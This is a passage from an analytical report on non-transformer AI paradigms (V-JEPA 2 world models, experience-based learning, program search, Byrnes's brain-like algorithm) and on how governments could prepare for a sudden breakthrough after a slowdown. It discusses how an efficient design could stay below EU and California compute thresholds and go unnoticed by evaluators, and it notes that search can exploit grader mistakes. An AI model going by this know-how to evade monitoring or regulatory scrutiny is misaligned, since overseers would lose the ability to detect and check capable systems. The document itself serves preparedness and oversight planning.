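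Video alone doesn't show what would happen if the system acted differently, and text limits causal understanding in the same way. In the second stage, the researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and a record of the arm's movements. It learned to estimate the next encoding from the current one and a movement. The recordings included both failed and successful attempts, with no labels to tell them apart.

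To plan, the system receives a picture of the goal and looks for the action *a* that minimises this distance:

distance = |P(a, z) − z_goal|

Here z is the encoding of what the camera sees, z_goal is the encoding of the goal picture, and P is the predictor. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the predicted encoding and those in the goal encoding. If the goal were (2, 5), an action with the predicted result (2, 4) would have a distance of 1 and be preferred to one with the predicted result (4, 1), which has a distance of 6. Real encodings contain about 360,000 numbers.

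The system tests 800 random movements in the model, keeps the best, and draws new candidates similar to them. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement, which covers at most about 13 cm. The camera then takes a new picture and the system plans again.

The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate robot actions from over a million recordings.

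| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With 20 trials per task, a result of 80% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. This noise may explain why, in the table, the system scored higher at picking up and placing a cup than at grasping one, even though picking up a cup requires grasping it.

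Assran and colleagues also controlled the arm with Cosmos, a video-generating model trained on 20 million hours of video. Cosmos needed 4 minutes to plan each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. This is more direct evidence for LeCun's claim that predicting encodings is a more efficient basis for planning than generating video. But Assran and colleagues believed that nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before, so a team that specialised in it might get better results.

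The main objection is that these plans are very short. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the arm grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. Without these pictures, the system would have to plan many steps ahead. Prediction errors accumulate over those steps, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten options per step, there are 100,000 five-step plans and 10 billion ten-step plans.

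Supporters reply that a world model could plan at several levels, choosing broad steps first and filling in the details later. Transformer describes the hope that this would extend to office work, where people break a goal such as entering a new market into smaller and smaller tasks. V-JEPA 2 does not show that such planning works. A language model could also supply the intermediate goals. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting world models to language models so that people can state goals in words.

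Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that researchers around LeCun published preprints in May in which they found support for the choice of what JEPA predicts, but also found that current models remain brittle. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne*, reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study in October in which they say a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. A better picture of the world would be valuable, but it does not establish that the smaller model can do more useful work.

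LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* lists Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures among the investors. The company plans to publish code and has an early partnership with Nabla, a French digital health company. According to The News' *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, AMI wants to work with manufacturers, biomedical companies and robot makers and eventually build a "universal world model", but LeCun has given no date for a first model. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says the project starts with fundamental research and cannot produce revenue within months.

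AMI's funding is large for a new company but small compared with the budgets of the leading language-model developers. Anthropic spent nearly ten times that amount on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO* reports that other companies are building world models, including Google DeepMind and World Labs. It adds that World Labs raised about $1 billion and has released a product, Atlas, to developers. The label "world model" covers very different products, and LeBrun himself predicted that every company would soon adopt it to raise money.

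### Learning from experience

V-JEPA 2 learns from recordings, whereas a reinforcement learning system acts, receives rewards and changes its behaviour. One of the field's basic methods is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system appears to use the same algorithm. The system keeps an estimate, V, of how much future reward to expect from each situation, and updates it after every step:

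new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

Here *s* is the old situation, *s′* is the next one, and *r* is the reward received in moving between them. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets measures how much better or worse the outcome was than estimated.

Suppose a robot moves from point A to point B and then to a charger, where it receives a reward of 1. All estimates start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

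| After trip | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Many | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first trip, only the estimate for B changes, because the robot receives no reward at A and does not yet expect any at B. On the second trip, the estimate for A rises by 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The robot therefore learns that A is valuable before it receives any reward there. But the reward's effect on the estimates moves back only one step per trip, so it would take at least a thousand trips to reach the start of a thousand-step task. More elaborate versions of the method move it back faster.

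Silver and Sutton argue that this kind of learning should become the main source of AI's abilities. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* summarises their 2025 paper on an "Era of Experience". They want agents that keep adapting for months or years and use internal simulations to predict the consequences of their actions. Silver considers language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge. His work on games supports this view. AlphaGo Zero, which he helped create at DeepMind, learned the board game Go without data from human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

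Go is an unusually favourable case because the rules are fixed, the winner is always clear, and a computer can simulate a game perfectly. The mathematical results of 2026 show that starting from human knowledge does not have to limit a system to what people already know. The models that produced those results learned from human text first, and much of their later progress probably came from trial and error on problems with checkable answers. This supports Silver and Sutton's view of the value of experience, but gives little reason to discard human data.

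Experience is also slow to collect outside a computer. Waymo's cars have covered 200 million miles, which would take one car about 760 years of non-stop driving at 30 miles an hour, and the company has added billions of simulated miles. The language model that learned robot-sorting puzzles made about 350,000 attempts before it suddenly improved. If each attempt had been a one-hour laboratory experiment, a single machine would have needed 40 years. A thousand machines could finish in two weeks, but they would cost far more than running the puzzles on chips.

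Simulation is the obvious reply and works well for driving and games, but Sutton distrusts it. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with a former student. The two call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator or agent. An agent can only roughly approximate the world, so it has to keep updating that approximation from its own experience. This is a good reason for an agent to keep learning after release, but not to reject simulation for early practice, since later experience can correct a simulator's errors.

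Sutton also says that continual backprop, a method he helped develop, contains the ideas needed to cure catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The method regularly resets a small share of a network's least useful units. Its inventors designed it mainly for a different problem, the gradual loss of a network's ability to learn anything new. To justify Sutton's confidence, the method would still have to preserve old skills in a large model over a long period.

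Another objection comes from Jerry Tworek, who led work on reasoning models at OpenAI and once thought large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports that he changed his mind because models' continued gains on tasks researchers had designed did not fully carry over to the vaguer problems that users bring. He now thinks reinforcement learning is only one way to learn from experience. Someone learning to kick a ball tries many times and adjusts, whereas someone learning mathematics may read a definition, compare it with other ideas and understand it without any reward. Current reinforcement learning also compares many parallel attempts at the same task, which a system can't do when it faces a real situation only once.

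Tworek and Rohan Anil, a former pretraining lead for Google's Gemini models, founded Core Automation to make the ability to learn part of the architecture itself. They want a model to decide which experiences to keep and turn them into lasting changes without being retrained in a lab. They do not insist on abandoning the transformer. Anil adds that a new architecture must run efficiently on existing chips and suit both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which many designs that look good on pretraining alone might not do.

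Silver's own company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion without an established commercial product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge for itself. His main inspiration is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also mastered chess. In September, Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that six more people had joined as co-founders. The company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google Cloud, according to Stanciuc's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (2026), so it still needs large amounts of compute even without human data.

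### Program search and neurosymbolic systems

A program-search system looks for an explicit set of instructions that solves a problem, and tests each candidate by running it. Suppose the task is to turn one coloured grid into another, and the system has 50 basic operations, such as rotating a shape or filling an area. These can form about 10¹⁷ ten-step programs, which would take about 3,000 years to check at a million tests a second. If a neural network narrows each step to three likely operations, only 59,049 programs remain, and checking them takes a fraction of a second.

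Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or programs. The network supplies good guesses, and the program provides exact steps that people can inspect. Earlier attempts relied on people to write the rules. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. The rules left out everything the doctors knew but could not put into words. Language models reduce that problem because they can write programs from examples and vague descriptions.

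Chollet's case for program search starts from his definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had (*On the Measure of Intelligence*, 2019). A high score on a familiar task may show only that the system has practised a lot. Chollet therefore designed ARC-AGI so that each puzzle has its own rule, which a solver has to infer from a few examples using only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry. He thinks people solve such puzzles by assembling a new procedure from familiar parts, and that a network trained only to predict text mostly retrieves procedures it has already seen.

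The scores partly support him. By 2024, larger language models had made little progress, and GPT-4o solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles when it answered directly. That June, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This method solved 50% of the public evaluation puzzles.

The method works because a checker can find one good answer among thousands of bad ones. If only one program in 2,000 is correct, 8,000 attempts have a 98% chance of including at least one correct program, but the system needs the checker to identify it. A good checker therefore turns a high pass@k score, which measures whether any of k attempts succeeds, into a high success rate in practice. For ARC-AGI the check is imperfect, because a program can reproduce all the examples and still contain the wrong rule.

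OpenAI's o3 then reached 87.5% in December 2024 by reasoning at length. Chollet suggested that o3 was in effect searching through programs written in ordinary language, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to confirm this. His group released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Leading models at first solved a few per cent of it, but GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54% by December.

Chollet was right that larger pretrained models would not solve the puzzles by answering directly. But the progress came from making language models reason or search for longer, so it did not require replacing them. In July 2025, his group previewed a third version, which uses small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by acting, so it tests exploration, which static puzzles cannot measure.

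A language model joined to a proof checker is a neurosymbolic system by the usual definition. The network proposes steps, and a program such as Lean accepts or rejects each one by exact rules. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis fits this description, and so does AlphaEvolve, although it tests its programs instead of proving them correct. The companies that build language models are therefore among the main investors in neurosymbolic AI, whether or not they use the term. Chollet co-founded a smaller company, Ndea, in 2025 to combine program search with deep learning.

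A stricter definition would require the system to store what it learns as explicit programs and build on them. Proof libraries do part of this, since a proved theorem can become a single step in later proofs. But what the model has learned about which steps are worth trying remains in its parameters. A growing library could therefore give a system lasting new tools without changing how it chooses between them.

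Like reinforcement learning, program search is weakest where no program can check the answer. It is reasonable to have the program call a neural network for the uncertain parts, or to have another model grade the result, but both bring back the errors that exact checking was meant to remove. Searching through thousands of candidates makes this worse, because the search may find the one that best exploits the grader's mistakes.

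### A simple algorithm like the brain's

The three approaches so far have working systems and published results. Byrnes's argument concerns an algorithm that nobody has found. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, uses "foom" for a very rapid rise from unimpressive AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in essentially every field. The argument has four premises:

1. The brain proves that a better algorithm exists. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome and changed little after humans and chimpanzees diverged, yet it allowed people to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes thinks most of the credit belongs to a largely uniform learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

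2. Language models lack this algorithm. They get most of their ability from imitating human text, which brings rapid progress but makes it hard to go much beyond human knowledge. Byrnes does not expect them ever to found a company and bring it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

3. The algorithm will need very little compute. Byrnes guesses that one gaming chip could run it at human speed and even train it from scratch, with about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022.

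4. Little work will separate the first impressive version from superintelligence. Byrnes estimates 0–30 person-years of research.

If all four hold, an obscure research project could become superintelligence within two years, perhaps within a single training run. Byrnes expected the new paradigm to arrive roughly 5 to 25 years after 2025 but stressed that nobody knows. Funding would give little warning, because he thinks the important work is small experiments by researchers who publish openly.

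Byrnes's estimate, a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, is about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ten H100 chips at full speed could perform that much arithmetic in about 23 days, close to the couple of weeks that Byrnes suggests. xAI used about 25,000 times as much compute for Grok 4. One commenter on the essay estimated the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 15 times Byrnes's figure, and put its cost at roughly $200,000, which thousands of organisations could afford.

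In the most detailed reply, a commenter named Ryan accepts that a very different paradigm is possible but expects it to improve gradually. He thinks an inefficient version will come before an efficient one, and that developers could get useful results from it early by running it on a huge cluster or combining it with language models. He therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, a much larger cluster will have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research.

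Both sides use Go as evidence. Byrnes points out that getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player was hard, but making it far better than any human took very little extra work. Ryan replies that Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range. He estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. For more general AI, he expects slower gains, of about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same improvement would take about 40,000 times more compute.

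How long this would take depends on the size of the first working version. If it ran on ten chips, 300 times as much compute would mean 3,000 chips, which many companies already own. Even 40,000 times as much would mean 400,000 chips, about the number in the largest training systems of 2026. A leading laboratory could supply that almost immediately, so Ryan's estimate of the compute would still allow a sudden jump. But if the first version needed 100,000 chips, a 300-fold increase would take 30 million, more than all the AI chips companies had bought by the end of 2025. The third premise is therefore central to the argument for speed.

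The fourth premise depends on whether an incomplete version of the algorithm would be useful. Another commenter argues that it would be, because evolution built the brain through many small changes, each of which had to help an animal survive. If the algorithm has 20 important components, researchers might find a few, produce a modest AI, and then spend years on the rest. A third commenter counters that engineers developed the steam engine gradually, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

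Byrnes answers that gradual progress could go unnoticed, because people will ignore a new paradigm until it does something language models can't. Language models already do a great deal, so most of the work on the new paradigm may be done by the time it surpasses them. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, and it becomes stronger as language models improve. It fails if developers can add early components of the new paradigm to language models, because progress would then show up in ordinary products. Ryan expects them to do that, but Byrnes doubts it because he thinks the cortical algorithm is the essential component and laboratories already know about most of the others.

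An older essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, argues more broadly against sudden jumps, on the grounds that brains are already fairly efficient and that intelligence depends on compute in predictable ways. A critic objected that the same reasoning seems to rule out the large gap between humans and chimpanzees. The history of AI somewhat supports the gradual view. The transformer had only a modest advantage over LSTMs in small experiments, and the advantage appeared to grow with compute. An algorithm that reached human-level ability on a gaming chip would have to behave very differently. But the transformer is only one change of architecture, and all its successors have also relied on large amounts of data.

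Events in 2026 have weakened the second premise. Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, comparable to programming software, and used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might stay unsolved despite heavy investment. Claude then made essential contributions to the proof of the hypothesis, and METR's best guess is that AI accounts for most of the recent research speed-up at Anthropic. These results make it more likely that language models will help find a brain-like algorithm, if one exists, or reach the same abilities first, though they do not show that language models can run a company for years without help.

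The brain is strong evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, but much weaker evidence of how soon anyone will discover the method or how abruptly it would improve. One commenter who takes the possibility seriously gives about a 20% chance of AGI within ten years if current progress stalls. Even a much smaller chance would matter, because a breakthrough on a few chips would be hard to notice.

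### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Maturity | Need for compute | Gap it might close |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models | Short robot tasks; video generation and driving simulation in use | High for training on video | Causal understanding, especially of physical events |
| Learning from experience | Superhuman in games; already part of language-model training | High, plus slow and costly real-world trials | Learning after release |
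| Program search | In use for mathematics and software | Flexible, but rises with the number of candidates | Learning a rule from few examples; reliable reasoning |
| Brain-like learning | No demonstration | Very low according to Byrnes; initially high according to critics | Possibly all five |

Program search is the most mature of the three approaches, mainly because it works so well with language models. There is a clearer case that world models supply something text lacks, but the published robot results cover only tasks that last a few minutes at most. Learning from experience has produced its most impressive results in games, and its supporters have yet to show that an agent can improve for months in an open environment without forgetting what it learned earlier.

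Most of these systems use transformers. V-JEPA 2 uses them in its encoder and in both predictors, and language models write the programs in most recent work on program search. Existing companies could therefore adopt much of this research quickly, with the chips and software they already have. But if compute grew more slowly after 2030, they would have less of it for training on video, practising in simulation and testing candidate programs. Only an algorithm as efficient as the one Byrnes imagines would be largely unaffected.

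## Why a late breakthrough could find institutions unprepared, and how to prepare

A slowdown would give institutions more time to prepare for transformative AI, but they might not use it. Planners worry that several years of slow progress could discredit the forecasts and lead governments and companies to cut funding for this preparation. Someone might then find a much better design that runs immediately on chips already in data centres. The evidence is stronger for some of these steps than for others, and the breakthrough would be a serious surprise only if most of them happened.

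### How the surprise could develop

A long slowdown would prove many current forecasts wrong. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing trends predict AGI in the 2030s. Forecasters also lack a strong record. In an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI, the experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. If AGI had not arrived by 2040, officials could reasonably trust forecasters less, but they would be wrong to conclude that AGI was still far away, because they could infer little from a failed forecast about how close the next breakthrough was. Sarma and colleagues add that pessimistic forecasts can reduce investment or make people complacent.

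Slower AI progress could plausibly lead to budget cuts. In both of its slow-progress scenarios, the Government Office for Science assumes that falling investment restricts safety research. In one of them, Slow Burn, a market correction in 2028 ruins many start-ups, and leading developers put more effort into selling existing models. Even so, AI agents delete people's emails by mistake, and hostile states use them to influence voters. Governments would therefore probably keep some staff working on AI, but assign them to existing harms rather than to systems far more capable than any in use.

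The claim that a new design could spread quickly on existing hardware is better supported. Genewein and colleagues point out that better algorithms have the same effect as a larger stock of chips. If a new design repeated the transformer's estimated 29-fold gain over LSTMs, the chips expected by the end of 2027, equivalent to 100 million H100s, could do the work of 2.9 billion. Institutions would have several years' warning of a design that needed a new kind of chip, but most current candidates run on existing chips.

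### What earlier funding collapses did to expertise

AI research has had two long funding collapses, often called AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that it had delivered far less than its supporters promised. Public funding fell sharply, and only a few British universities kept substantial AI research. The American defence research agency DARPA also cut its support. Britain increased funding again in 1983 through the Alvey programme, after Japan announced an ambitious computing project. By then some researchers had left, including Geoffrey Hinton, who moved to the United States after finding little support in Britain.

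The second collapse began in the late 1980s, when the market for specialised AI computers failed and companies found that rule-based expert systems were expensive to maintain. Neural networks also went out of fashion for much of the 1990s and 2000s, though small groups kept working on them. In 2012 Hinton and two students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained their network in less than a week on two gaming chips.

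AlexNet, in 2012, is the closest historical match for a breakthrough that catches institutions unprepared, because a small group using ordinary hardware overtook the field with an unfashionable method. But the network's basic design dated from the 1980s, and another ten years passed before ChatGPT brought neural networks to wide public attention. A government that started preparing in 2012 would have had plenty of time.

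The collapses are also an imperfect guide to what would happen now. They reduced research funding, but hardly any public bodies oversaw AI then, so there is little precedent for what would happen to such bodies. AI companies also have far more revenue today, so a market correction would probably leave much more expertise in industry than survived in the 1970s. Publicly funded experts who work on dangers that have not yet appeared would be most at risk.

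### How the OECD and the British government describe slow progress

Two official sets of scenarios published in 2026 include a slowdown in AI progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes four scenarios. The British government's set has five.

| Scenario | Why progress slows | AI in 2030 | Breakthrough after 2030 |
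|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: Progress Stalls | Current methods reach fundamental limits | Completes software tasks of about 4 hours | No scenario |
| OECD: Progress Slows | Current methods mature and the easy gains run out | Completes software tasks of about 2 days | No scenario |
| UK: Slow Burn | Compute, data and current architectures all limit progress | Writes nearly all code, but is weak at open-ended work | Could surprise institutions |
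| UK: Open Frontier | Conflict disrupts the supply of chips | Similar abilities, with capable open models widely available | Transformative AI possible within the decade |

The OECD's scenarios use the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. For Progress Stalls, the OECD doubled the length that AI could manage in 2025. For Progress Slows, it assumed that each further doubling would take 30% longer than the one before. Public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours, which already exceeds the Progress Stalls figure. On METR's current trend, they will reach the Progress Slows figure of 48 hours around February 2027, more than three years ahead of that scenario. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since 2025, but a slowdown in 2029 would still start from much more capable systems than the OECD assumed. Governments would therefore have more to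 manage even while progress was slow.

Hobbs and colleagues mention a late breakthrough only briefly. Some of the experts they consulted expect fairly slow progress until 2030 but think AI will match or surpass people in most abilities in later decades. The paper doesn't explore how that change would happen or what governments should do in the meantime.

The Government Office for Science considers a late breakthrough in the outlook to 2040 for its Slow Burn scenario, in which AI progress slows. Developers would probably keep looking for new designs, perhaps ones that depend less on scaling. If they succeeded, organisations might have had more time to prepare, or they might be caught off guard. The office does not say which is more likely. It treats the slowdown as a sign that transformative AI needs fundamentally new architectures, although shortages of compute and data also hold back progress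 in the scenario.

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the Government Office for Science's five scenarios to its own work, in the only case study the Office includes. The department took advanced AI as given and used three of the scenarios, leaving out the two slow ones. That was a sensible way to test the health system against powerful AI, but the exercise never considered a slowdown followed by an unexpected breakthrough.

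### What compute thresholds would miss

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties, such as testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents. Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

A more efficient design weakens this presumption because a developer could stay just below the threshold and still produce a model comparable to one far above it. With a 29-fold gain, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would match a conventional run of 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and with a 50-fold gain it could match the run that trained Grok 4.

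Many companies could afford such a run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 3,000 chips could complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about 96 days. Renting them at $3 an hour each would cost about $21 million.

In the EU, a model can fall under Article 51 because of its training compute or because its measured capabilities have a high impact. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of scientists. Better Regulation's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider. The first three are the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute, and an efficient new design might look small on all of them. Later factors include the model's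 abilities, its autonomy and its number of users, so the Commission could still designate such a model if someone noticed it.

The Commission's current priorities do not help much with this problem. According to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

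Pressure to raise the compute threshold will probably grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that more than 200 notable models will have passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. The projection is still 61 if progress disappoints and investment stops growing. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would spare regulators a lot of routine work on conventional models, but a design that used compute 29 times as efficiently could match a conventional training run of 2.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP without exceeding the threshold.

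A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California adopted the same threshold later that year in SB 53, which applies some of its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with an efficient new design could therefore fall below both thresholds. As passed, the law requires state officials to consider each year, from 2027, whether its definitions need updating.

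### Why evaluators might not notice

Most tests of advanced AI are designed for systems that take instructions in text, use software tools and keep the same abilities after testing. A world model that controls a robot could not take many of these tests. If a system kept learning after release, a test result from January might be a poor guide to what it could do in June. Safety methods that rely on reading a model's reasoning may not work on systems that reason in some other form.

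Regulators and researchers also focus on a few large companies, which makes sense while the most capable models need the most compute. A slowdown could narrow their attention further. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, only one or two developers keep paying for the largest systems, and about three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. In the plateau scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, by contrast, the leading work shifts to smaller, cheaper models that run locally. Regulators and researchers who followed only the largest training runs would miss much of that work.

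In a useful exercise, the Government Office for Science asks planners to suppose that another developer gains an edge and the large technology companies don't catch up as quickly as everyone expects. If Byrnes is right about a brain-like algorithm, the early work might even be published openly, so the difficulty would be recognising its importance.

Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking five kinds of indicator: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic effects, investment in compute, and abilities that matter for national security. None of these directly tracks new designs. The reasoning and national security indicators could reveal an unusually capable new system, but only after someone had built it and let evaluators test it.

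### The case for waiting

The strongest reason to wait is that new designs have usually taken years to mature and spread. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and developers have introduced linear attention gradually. In Slow Burn, legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition limit how widely organisations use AI. A better design might improve reliability, but it would not remove legal liability or public opposition. Governments could respond to job losses and other economic effects as they appeared.

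This argument is weaker for security. A single company or government could use a new model to find software vulnerabilities long before most organisations had adopted it. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security measures on demonstrated abilities and economic measures on observed effects.

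Even economic policy needs some early work, because retraining programmes, stronger unemployment insurance and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs take years to legislate and put in place. A decade of slow AI progress would be a good time to set them up, and they would be useful even if a breakthrough never came.

Preparation also has drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups, discourage open-source work and hold back defensive uses of AI. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that rules deterred researchers from pursuing.

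Suppose a team of 50 evaluators costs $20 million a year, or $200 million over ten years, and an unprepared response to a breakthrough would cause $100 billion of avoidable damage. The team would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that outcome by 0.2 percentage points. But nobody can measure such a small change in probability, and assuming a large enough disaster would justify almost any budget. Sarma and colleagues raise the same objection and favour measures that are useful in many different futures. Evaluation and monitoring fit that description better than strict rules for systems that do not exist.

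### Five ways to prepare

Regulators could classify models mainly by what they can do and use compute only as a first filter. The main drawback is the need for testing, because a developer can calculate the compute of a training run in advance but can measure a model's abilities only after at least some training. Lowering the compute threshold instead would be impractical. The EU would have to lower its threshold to about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP to catch a model that used a 29-fold gain in compute efficiency to match a conventional model of 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models that had probably passed 10²³ FLOP by May 2025, so regulators would have to check hundreds of conventional models to find one with such a design.

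Thresholds based on ability can fail if the tests miss an unfamiliar skill or if a developer submits a version made specially for the tests. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public ranking in 2025. Testing the released model would prevent this manipulation, but regulators would then find dangerous abilities only after release.

Governments could also guarantee several years of funding for permanent evaluation teams, such as those at Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They would have to pay skilled people, and give them computing power, through years when little seems to happen. Without a guarantee, these teams would be an obvious target for cuts during a slowdown. Even a well-funded team could be unprepared for a new architecture if it spent ten years refining tests for language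 models. To prevent this, it could test at least one very different system each year, such as a robot's world model or a model that reasons in vectors. This would also give the team experience of working with small companies.

A third measure is to agree in advance which events should make officials reconsider their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, AI completing software projects of several weeks without help, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Setting such triggers takes little effort, but they can become outdated. If METR's current trend continues, AI will complete two-week software tasks about half the time by around May 2027. A slowdown that began in 2029 would then come after the first trigger had been met, and officials would need a different one to alert them to a new design.

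Triggers can also fail because nobody acts on them. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise against tying a fixed response to each indicator, since people will dispute what a milestone means and the right response will depend on circumstances. A workable compromise is to require a review and a written decision by a set date, without prescribing the outcome.

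Tracking new designs would give officials the earliest warning. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* already treats new architectures and training paradigms as one of its main drivers of change, with Nested Learning, the approach behind Hope, as an example. But it covers only the next 36 months. A public tracking team would need a few researchers and enough computing power to repeat promising experiments. Its main problem would be false alarms, because most designs that look good in small tests turn out not to matter. It could also miss a design that a company kept secret.

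Finally, institutions can make plans that do not depend on one kind of AI. For example, a health service could plan for software that suddenly does most of its administrative work, whether that software is a language model or something else. Sarma and colleagues argue that technical expertise, the ability to evaluate systems and international contacts would stay useful even if AI were based on a fundamentally different paradigm. These plans mostly take up senior officials' time. They can fail if they are so general that nobody knows what to do in an emergency. A useful test would start from Slow Burn in 2033, with reduced budgets and staff, and then announce that a small company has trained a far more capable system. The exercise would show whether a department's plan relied on a team that had closed in 2031.

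### From a signal to a decision

Suppose the EU has a small tracking team in 2034, after five years of slow progress. The team has agreed on a trigger in advance: a new design must be at least ten times as efficient as a well-tuned transformer at 10²² FLOP, and its advantage must grow with scale. A start-up with 12 employees then publishes these results:

| Transformer's training compute | Gain of the new design |
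|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 5 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 8 |
| 10²² FLOP | 13 |

The gain rises by a factor of about 1.6 at each step. If that continued, the gain would reach about 53 at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The start-up could then match a transformer trained at the threshold with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take 500 H100s about 11 days. The extrapolation covers three orders of magnitude, so it justifies further investigation but is not strong enough evidence for regulation.

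1. **Repeat the experiment, within six weeks.** The tracking team and a university train both designs independently. A transformer run of 10²² FLOP costs about $21,000 at $3 per chip-hour, so even 20 runs would cost less than half a million dollars. If the advantage disappears once the transformer is properly tuned, the team records the result and stops.

2. **Test the model's abilities, within another month.** The evaluation team asks the start-up for access to its largest model. It tests the model on private tasks, including unfamiliar problems and cybersecurity, and compares it with a transformer that has the same loss, to see whether the design does more than save compute.

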